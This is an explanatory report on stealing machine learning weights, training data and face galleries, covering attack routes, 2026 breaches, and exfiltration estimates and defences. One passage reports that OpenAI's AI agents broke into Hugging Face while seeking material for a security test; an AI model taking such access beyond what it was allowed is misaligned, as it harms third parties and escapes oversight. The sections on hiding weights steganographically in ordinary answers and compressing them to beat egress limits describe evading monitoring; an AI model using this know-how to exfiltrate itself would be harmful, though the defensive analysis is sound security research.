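# Theft of machine learning models and training data, and the intelligence value of face recognition datasets

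## What is there to steal in a machine learning system?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Model theft means copying such a program without the owner's permission, and data theft means taking the examples used to train it or the records it works with. Some thieves break into the computers that hold the model or data. Others send many queries to a public service and use the answers to reconstruct part of the model or data behind it. A company can lose exclusive use of a product that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone who has never heard of the company can lose their anonymity because its databases held a photograph of their face. Intelligence services are particularly interested in faces because a face can link an alias to a real name and cannot be replaced.

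### Training, weights and data

Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of small calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by its own multiplier, called a weight, then combines the results and passes them on. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as feeding the network examples and, when it makes mistakes, adjusting the strength of its connections to improve the result. Those strengths are the weights, and nobody chooses their values individually. In a network that works on images, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to whole objects such as faces. Once training ends, the weights store everything the network needs to produce these responses.

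The examples a model learns from are its training data. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from billions or trillions of them. A trained model can run without its training data, so the weights and the data can be kept on different machines, and a thief can steal one without the other.

Developers build a large model in stages. Pre-training uses most of the data and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then adapts for use. One form of post-training, called fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, such as radiological images. Finally, the developer builds a system around the model by adding a chat window, filters against harmful requests and connections to other software. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download,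 which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

### The things worth taking

For most purposes, the weights are the most valuable part of a model to steal. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argued in a study of how to protect weights that they combine all the costly ingredients of a model, namely the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

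A thief avoids that training cost and needs only two more things. The first is the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The second is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. The thief also runs the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

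Unfinished weights have value too. Developers save copies, or checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint already reflects most of the expensive computation. A thief with chips and data could finish the training. A base model is valuable for a similar reason, because post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training, although it takes a lot of human labour. The value of fine-tuned weights may lie in what the fine-tuning added. If a hospital fine-tunes a freely downloadable model on its own scans, for example, the only secret is what the model learned from those patients' scans.

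Training data varies more. RAND gave it less attention than weights partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so never had exclusive control of it. This reasoning applies well to web text but less well to private records or labelled faces. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, a developer of face recognition wants pictures of millions of people, ideally thousands of varied pictures of each, all labelled with the correct identity. Such a collection is expensive, so many researchers gathered photographs from the web instead. The owners of several of those collections later withdrew them over privacy and ethics concerns.

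Source code and training methods are a separate target from a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen methods help a thief build later models, unlike stolen weights, which provide one working model.

Thieves may also target user logs and access credentials, which have little to do with how the model works. A chatbot service may keep logs of what its users typed and how the chatbot replied, including draft contracts, unreleased software and questions about an illness. A thief looking for secrets may want little else. Access credentials, such as passwords, keys and login tokens, are valuable because they let a thief into other systems. A customer's API key lets a thief use the model at the customer's expense, and an engineer's login to the storage system might give access to the weights themselves.

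### White-box and black-box access

What a thief can do next depends on which of these assets they hold. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs, as any paying customer can.

Usage of "white-box" varies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the term for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and calls an attacker who has the weights but not the data "gray-box". The looser sense of "white-box", which requires only the weights, suits a discussion of theft, because a thief who takes the weights will often not have the data and may want the weights in order to learn about it.

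An attacker who has the weights can follow every intermediate calculation and work out exactly how a small change to any pixel of an input would alter the output. The attacker can also run the model as often as the hardware allows, without a provider seeing the traffic, limiting the rate or closing the account. An attacker who can only query the model, which is called black-box access, has to estimate the effect of each change by trial and error. This is harder when the service returns only an answer, such as "cat", than when it also returns a numerical confidence. But black-box access costs little and needs no break-in, and NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical.

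### How a computer recognises a face

Face recognition systems have one more asset that can be stolen, the stored faces of the people they can recognise. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes three operations that most systems share: detection, feature extraction and comparison.

A detector first finds the face in the picture, then typically straightens, crops and shrinks it. The resulting image is often 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a face template, or embedding. Developers trained this network on many different pictures of each of many people, adjusting its weights until pictures of the same person gave similar lists and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones, whatever the lighting, angle or expression.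 A template therefore describes the face and leaves out, as far as possible, the circumstances of the photograph.

The last step compares two templates. Developers tend to keep the exact method secret, but the National Academies note that it generally treats each template as a point or arrow in a space of many dimensions, and measures either the distance between the two or the angle between them. A common choice based on the angle is cosine similarity. For templates a and b, each a list of n numbers,

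cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖, the length of a, is √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The result runs from −1 to 1. Take toy templates of two numbers each. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the two arrows point almost the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, and the arrows stand at right angles.

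The operator then sets a threshold, and the system reports any pair that scores above it as a match. The score is not a probability. Developers use their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and at least one from 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.9 may mean quite different things in different products. A low score is only weak evidence that two photographs show different people, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of a stranger.

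### Errors, and the size of the search

The threshold affects how often the system makes two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly counts as matches. A missed match is a pair of pictures of the same person that scores below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Which error is worse depends on how the system is used. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a phone lock, where it is better to refuse the owner occasionally than to open for somebody else.

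To compare products fairly, testers hold one error rate constant and measure the other. In *FRTE Demographics*, a table of test results last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in every 100,000 comparisons of different people produce false matches overall. The rate still differs by age, sex and region of birth, and one possible cause is too few faces from some groups in the training data. According to the National Academies, most algorithms produce false matches more often among women than men, and among the very young and the very old.

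A false match rate of 3 in 100,000 is very low for one-to-one verification, but it produces many errors when a system searches a large gallery. In verification, the system makes a single comparison to check that a face belongs to the expected person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. In one-to-many search, the system identifies a person by comparing the new face with a stored gallery of known faces and returning the closest. If it compares the new face one by one with 12 million other people's faces, the same rate gives about 360 false matches per search. To average one false match in every ten searches, the operator would need a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

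Searching a large gallery for one face is feasible because the highest similarity score among strangers rises only slowly as the gallery grows. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is only slightly taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. With good photographs of cooperative subjects, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. One such search can take a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so anyone who holds a gallery can use it without a data centre. Accuracy falls sharply with poor pictures, and the algorithms almost always fail to tell identical twins apart.

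Those figures hold only if the person is in the gallery. Often the person is not, and the search still ranks a stranger as the closest match. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, treat this as a central problem of one-to-many search. Earlier researchers mostly tried to solve it with a threshold on the similarity score, but Bhatta and colleagues examine the other stored photographs of the top-ranked person. Police investigators commonly use no threshold. Their systems always return a fixed number of the most similar faces, and a human reviewer has to decide whether any of them is the right person.

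### The training set and the gallery

A face recognition system uses two easily confused collections of faces: the training set, from which the model learned, and the gallery, which holds the people the system can recognise. Facebook's researchers trained a much-improved face network in 2014 on pictures of 4,030 people, when other face recognition systems were already searching among tens of millions. Adding a person to a gallery requires no new training. The operator runs a photograph through the finished model and stores the resulting template with a name, a location or a web address.

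A stolen model can compare any two photographs, but on its own it cannot name the person in either. A stolen gallery of named photographs works with any face recognition model, including one the thief downloads for free. Stolen templates are harder to use, because templates from one model are not compatible with those from another, so the thief needs access to the original model to search them with a new photograph. Attackers can, however, turn a template back into a rough likeness of the face. A training set can also serve as a gallery if its identity labels are real names rather than arbitrary numbers.

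These assets also differ in size. A template is commonly 512 numbers long, and each number can take up four bytes. Large models often use two bytes for each weight.

| Asset | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One face template | 512 × 4 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Templates of 100 million people | 2,048 bytes × 100 million | about 205 GB |
| One small colour picture of each, uncompressed | 112 × 112 × 3 bytes × 100 million | about 3.8 TB |
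| A model with one trillion weights | 2 bytes × 1 trillion | 2 TB |

The templates of 100 million people thus take up about a tenth of the space of one very large language model. Adding names, at 100 bytes a person, takes only another 10 GB. RAND considers the large size of frontier models an advantage for their defenders because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. Defenders of a face database have much less of this advantage.

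### Who bears the loss

All of this theft is copying, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. A developer whose weights leak loses exclusivity and control over who uses the model and for what. It can't change the stolen copy with an update or cut off its users by closing their accounts. If code or methods leak, the developer loses its lead over competitors. If training data leaks, it loses what it spent on collecting and labelling the data, and perhaps the trust of those who supplied it.

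Theft harms customers in other ways. A thief who uses a customer's stolen API key runs up charges on the customer's account. Stolen logs expose what customers typed, and stolen fine-tuned weights may let a competitor benefit from records that only the customer had. If the customer runs the face recognition system, as an airport or police force might, the stolen gallery probably belongs to the customer, not the developer.

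The people in the pictures are least able to respond to a theft. Many have no contract with either company and may not know that the database exists. A developer can train a new model and a customer can cancel a key, but EFF notes that people cannot easily change their biometrics after a breach. A stolen photograph with a name attached stays useful for years because current algorithms can match pictures of one person taken up to 18 years apart.

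## How do intruders reach models and training data?

Most of the methods an intruder can use to get a model or its training data also work against any other company. For example, an intruder can use a stolen password to get into an AI developer's storage. Only a few techniques depend on machine learning itself.

For a 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", single techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They included a technique if they found evidence of its use against real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that never became public. A real operation usually chains several techniques together.

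### RAND's nine categories

Four of RAND's nine categories cover ordinary hacking. One is running unauthorised code, where the attacker uses a software flaw to run a program on the target's machine. Often the software's maker has already issued a fix but the target has not installed it. A flaw the maker does not yet know about, called a zero-day, is more valuable, and RAND found prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million. For years, NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had a way into Apple's iMessage that let its clients run spyware on any iPhone without the owner noticing. Several layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but not a state that has 50 and can use one against each layer.

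Compromising credentials means logging in as an authorized user. A phishing service that gets past common two-step logins rents for $400 a month. In 2022 an attacker tricked Uber's staff to break into the company and get past its authentication app. Programmers also leave many passwords and keys in code they publish, so intruders can get these without tricking anyone. RAND was especially concerned about emergency accounts with access to almost everything, because some belong to legal or compliance staff who may know little about computer security.

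An attacker can also undermine the access control system, the software that controls who can see what. The intruders in the 2020 SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which gave them access to the cloud data of organisations they had already entered. Bypassing the system is simpler and requires only a wrong setting, a forgotten second login method, or an extra copy of the data on a less protected machine. In 2021 a misconfigured server at Verkada, which sells security cameras, exposed credentials that gave access to customers' private data.

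The AI-specific category has five vectors. Two, model extraction and distillation, copy a model through its public interface without a break-in. The other three exploit the software around the model: flaws in machine learning tools, tampered components, and prompts that make a system run an attacker's code. For example, an attacker can upload a dataset that runs a hidden program when the victim's software opens it, as happened at Hugging Face in 2026. Most of RAND's experts agreed that nobody yet knew how well attacks in this category would work for stealing model weights.

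The remaining four categories go beyond ordinary hacking. RAND's "nontrivial access" covers wiretaps, attacks on networks cut off from the internet, and interception of signals that leak from equipment. Working electronics give off faint radio waves, and an attacker with a suitable receiver can sometimes use them to reconstruct what a machine is processing. Physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors that range from planting a small device to military takeover. A doctored USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer costs only $180.

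In a supply chain attack, the intruder reaches the victim through a company or product it relies on. The thieves who took customer data from the US retailer Target got in through its heating and ventilation contractor. Human intelligence means gaining access through people, using bribes, extortion or pressure on the organisation. An intelligence service can also have its own agent apply for a job on the research team.

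### Five classes of attacker

An attacker's skill, money and time limit which of these routes it can use. RAND defines five classes of operation, labeled OC for "operational capacity", and matches each with a security level that should stop it. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues uses the same classes.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
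| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

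Insiders are in the same class as criminal groups. They have much less money and expertise, but they already have access to the building and the network, so a company has to invest about as much to stop them.

RAND and its experts scored how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

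The budgets are also a poor guide to what states can afford, because a state that has already found a zero-day or built a listening post can reuse it on the next target for little extra money. China requires anyone who finds a zero-day to report it to the government before telling the company responsible, so its agencies probably learn of most flaws found in the country before a fix exists.

Other routes are open to almost anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to score the theft of training methods rather than weights. The experts rated exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering and tampered software packages as feasible even for OC1, the least capable attackers. These attacks need little skill because they rely on defenders' mistakes. The same mistakes can expose weights and data, and they caused many of the security incidents at AI companies in 2026.

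### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI is a Californian company that runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer David (2026), reconstructs the sequence of events from statements by Fireworks and its customers. The intruder first read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test models, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included API keys and login tokens that the customers had stored there as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

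A second intrusion reached Fireworks through the outside cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident of its own on 23 October. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that an intruder used the provider to reach those machines the next day and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter said this breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

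On 9 November Fireworks revised its first account of the early October breach. Its investigation had found that the intruders reached customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks still had no evidence that anyone had read the prompts and answers passing through its service, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). David notes that Fireworks has not explained how the attackers got its internal credentials.

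Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 on a victim's account in a single day, and up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. Such a group mainly wants keys and tokens, so it may have come across the datasets and unfinished models while looking for credentials.

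### What the Fireworks breach did to its customers

Uber is one of three Fireworks customers that have published their own accounts. Its security team monitored a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for Fireworks to use. On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to read data there. Uber's alerts did not go off because the credentials were valid and the intruder followed a path that Uber had approved. Fireworks told Uber about the misuse on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Four days later Uber confirmed that the intruder had reached personal data, according to company notices described in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026). The credentials did not open any of Uber's other systems.

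The stolen data included images of driver's licences, with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, found nearly 7,900 affected people in state filings. Lazzaroni gives a national total of 149,346 from a Texas filing, though some of those people may not have had every kind of data stolen. The higher figure better reflects the size of the breach, since a state's own count usually covers only its residents. Each licence image also pairs a face with a legal name, so thousands of them form a small face recognition gallery.

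Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, lost actual training data. It had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area that contained agent traces, the records of what its coding agent did during users' sessions. Most dated from 2025 and came from users whose privacy settings allowed Cursor to train on them. The company gives the order of events in Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*:

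1. The attacker obtained the key, which Fireworks had exposed, and copied traces from the storage area.
2. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to log in to some of the online tools that Cursor's staff worked with.
3. From those tools the attacker reached archived source code, customer support messages and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
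4. With another stolen credential, the attacker got into the server cache behind Cursor's marketplace for extensions. On 29 October the attacker placed tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding extension, in the cache.

The tampered copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker never reached the separate system from which Cursor ships its own program. The original theft covered fewer than 0.05 percent of the users who had not switched on the stricter privacy setting, but it did so much damage because the training data accidentally included a few passwords and keys. Deleting them before sharing the traces would have stopped the attack at its second step.

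A victim may be slow to learn what it has lost, as the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) illustrates. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to sort its users' AI chats by topic or type so that customers could see how they were using AI. On 2 November Fireworks reported access to a small dataset, which turned out to hold only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data, and on 8 November it supplied the final list, which included chat transcripts from under 1 percent of Notion's workspaces.

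For most of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label identifying their author or source. The missing labels offer limited protection, because people often mention their employer, their colleagues or their own name while asking for help. Notion advised affected customers to treat the text as exposed and replace any password they had pasted into a chat.

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that nobody has publicly confirmed a single intrusion behind them. The companies shared a supplier that held their keys and data, so an intruder could read their files even if none of them made a mistake on its own network. Cursor did make the damage worse by leaving credentials in the traces.

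### Poisoned software and poisoned data

Intruders can also get in through free software that a company installs. In spring 2026 attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many different models. When a company installed one of these versions, the attackers' code searched its machines for credentials. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training examples for AI developers, confirmed that it was affected and said it was one of thousands of such companies. It holds both its clients' data and the personal records of the people it recruits.

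Hackers then claimed to have taken 4 TB of Mercor's data, including source code, video interviews with applicants and copies of identity documents. The amount and the list of contents come from the hackers, who would have reason to exaggerate if they wanted a ransom or a buyer. The claim is still worth taking seriously because the interviews and identity documents together would link applicants' faces to their names. At 25 frames a second, a 20-minute interview has 30,000 pictures of the same face, with changing expressions and head positions.

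In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruders then gained full control of the machine, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud and computing clusters, and over a weekend got into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that its AI agents had carried out the intrusion while looking for material that would help them on a security test.

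Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data. Tampering would have been more serious for everyone else, because many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, and a poisoned copy could have let intruders into their systems, much as LiteLLM let intruders into Mercor's.

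A company like Mercor can delay installing a new software package until others have checked it. Hugging Face hosts strangers' datasets, so it has to open their files and can only limit what those files can do.

### Insiders

An employee may not need to break in. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but agreed that insiders were a significant one. The best known case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven counts of theft of trade secrets, each carrying up to ten.

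Ding copied the material from May 2022 to April 2023. According to prosecutors, he pasted text from Google's internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The conversion helped him avoid immediate detection. During this time he was also working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance of a Google building in the United States, making it look as though he was at work there.

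The jury's verdict concerned more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Ding did not take a model, so a thief with the documents would still need data, chips and a great deal of engineering to build a working system.

Documents of this kind are also harder to guard than weights, because a person can remember the main ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added six vectors to RAND's catalogue, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts they consulted ranked human intelligence as their top concern. They had in mind both spies and researchers who unintentionally say too much at a conference.

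### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but an earlier case makes that doubtful. In October 2022 NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. Files from the breach, including the weights of NovelAI's image generator, soon spread over file-sharing networks, and hobbyists were running the generator on their own computers within days.

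NovelAI's announcement confirmed a break-in and mentioned proprietary software and source code, but not weights. Strangers were using the model, however, so it is hard to argue that a theft of weights was unconfirmed. Bengio and colleagues' statement is easier to defend if it was about leading general-purpose models, in which case it fits the public record. NovelAI's was a small image model, a few gigabytes in size, which the company had made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could already download. The statement was still wrong about models in general, because the NovelAI theft had happened three years earlier.

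The LLaMA leak of 2023 involved a much more capable model but no break-in. In February of that year, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link that let anyone download them. RAND cites LLaMA as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and a model from the French company Mistral as arguably a second. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

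In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights, and a recipient passed them on without permission. The developer lost control as completely as if intruders had taken the weights from its servers, but better security on those servers would not have helped. Meta could have kept control only by giving the files to fewer people or by letting researchers query the model without downloading it.

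Fireworks is a clearer case of intruders reaching weights, because the company has confirmed it. How much they gained is uncertain, since an "incomplete" model could be a valuable late checkpoint or a nearly useless part of a file. Fireworks has not publicly named the models or said that anyone took a working copy. Its business is built on open-weight models, so the secret part was probably what customers had added by fine-tuning.

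Intruders have taken the weights of a small commercial model and reached unfinished weights at a company that hosts other people's models. None of these cases is a break-in that took a complete frontier model, but if one had happened, the public would probably not know. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The NovelAI and LLaMA leaks became known because somebody wanted to share the weights, whereas a state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

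## How hard is it to carry a large model out of a data centre?

An intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to move them out of the owner's systems, a step called exfiltration. A leading model's size makes this slower and easier to notice. But thieves can compress the file, and a company that serves millions of users sends out so much data that thieves could hide the stolen weights in it.

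A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry that in about 4.4 hours, so a thief could copy the model overnight, while the staff were away. A more cautious thief might send only 1 megabyte per second, which is harder to notice among other traffic but takes about 23 days. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size, 125 GB, cuts the slow transfer to about a day and a half and the fast one to 17 minutes.

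The smallest downloadable version of Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, is 233 GB, according to *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* (Bartlett, 2026). Sending it at 1 megabyte per second would take 2.7 days.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

How fast a thief can safely send data depends on what the owner monitors. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a fairly careful owner, who checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal answers to customers. The thief controls the server that runs the model and can read the weights, but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The thief therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive, for example by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Hiding data in innocent-looking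 content is called steganography.

The number of days the theft takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the owner has the same chance p of noticing on each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

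Brown and colleagues based their estimates on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. They assumed that a thief could use at most 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and could hide data in at most a tenth of that text (about 5 bits per word). At those upper limits, the thief extracts 4.8 billion bits a day and needs 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to steal the model. Compressing the weights 32-fold reduces this to 188 days. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent per day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

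The same formula gives much shorter times for services that send more than text:

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

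The comparison between rows is more reliable than the times. The detection rate is a guess, and at 1 percent per day the thief's chance of success in the compressed, text-only case falls from 83 to 15 percent. The calculation also leaves out any extra suspicion caused by a faster theft, such as the suspicion that 200,000 new accounts all watching half an hour of video would probably raise. Still, video helps the thief far more than compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that send finished images, sound and video to users, so that its connection needs only enough bandwidth for text.

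### How small can stolen weights get?

Companies that run models compress them too, usually to a half or a quarter of their original size. They rarely go much further because the compressed model has to answer quickly and well every time. A thief can compress the weights more because they only have to be unpacked once, and that can be done slowly. The thief can then repair the damage from compression with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

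Brown and colleagues' method splits each layer's weights into small groups and stores a typical example of each kind of group in a list called a codebook. It then replaces every group with the number of the closest example. If a group has eight 16-bit weights (128 bits) and the codebook has 256 entries, an entry's number takes 8 bits, so the group shrinks sixteenfold, not counting the codebook itself. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, the thief looks up the entries and trains the result on general text and sample conversations.

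The researchers tried this on two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
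| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues round up to sixteenfold compression. Repairing it took further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that performed at chance, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

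But the exam score understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed model gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower, on average, than the original did. The larger model also did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the loss may be due more to the limited repair than to the model's size. A thief who had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to repair it more thoroughly.

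Brown and colleagues also suggest that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, because Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, could shrink 160-fold with little change in its weights. They measured only the average error in the weights and never tested whether the compressed model could answer questions. Roughly tenfold compression therefore looks realistic for a thief, while the 32-fold compression in the theft model is stronger than any in the table above. Neither test model is close to frontier size, so how well a leading model would work after compression is still a guess.

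### Changing the weights to frustrate a thief

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One used extra training to make the weights less alike, and so harder to compress. This made the compressed weights 3 to 10 percent larger, which would add less than four hours to a transfer that takes a day and a half.

Another defence is to keep changing the weights while the thief is copying them. Some pairs of weight tables in a language model affect its answers only through their product. The owner can multiply one table by a chosen matrix and the other by a matching inverse, which changes the stored numbers but leaves the product the same. Pieces stolen before and after a change then no longer fit together. But the thief can also calculate the unchanged product and use it to line the pieces up again with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The researchers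 recovered a single layer this way with a few dozen steps of training. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence might still make the theft harder, but they concluded that it is not enough alone.

The researchers' preferred defence was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the owner loaded that copy. Adding it takes a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning. It does not prevent theft, and they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. Heavy compression discards most of the fine detail in the weights, so it might also damage the watermark.

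### Limits on outbound traffic

An owner can also limit the total amount of data that leaves the data centre. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. The limit works even if the owner doesn't know how the thief got in or how they are hiding the data.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits of this kind around the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that it would very probably catch a thief before the transfer finished, even if the thief had taken over much of its network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that compression works against any such limit, because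 a smaller file uses less of the allowance.

The harder problem is that the data centre has to send the model's answers to users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 GB of text a day, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since. If a limit on outgoing data allowed that much text, a thief using a tenth of the allowance could remove a 2 TB model in 33 days, or in about two days if the model were compressed sixteenfold.

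Compressing the answers would allow a tighter limit. Text compresses much better than weights, especially if the sender and receiver have the same small language model. The small model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the predictions. Rinberg and colleagues shrank real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size using small models trained on the same topics. At that ratio, 600 GB becomes 60 GB, and the thief would need about three weeks instead of two days.

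They also tried a much more extreme test, in which a large model behind the limit sent out only ten yes-or-no answers to a small model's questions. The small model then revised its solution. On questions from a difficult exam that the small model had failed but a larger one could solve, it got 7.9 percent right after this exchange and 6.5 percent right when it answered its own questions, so the large model's help added little. The researchers had given the large model the correct answers for reference, which a real service could not do.

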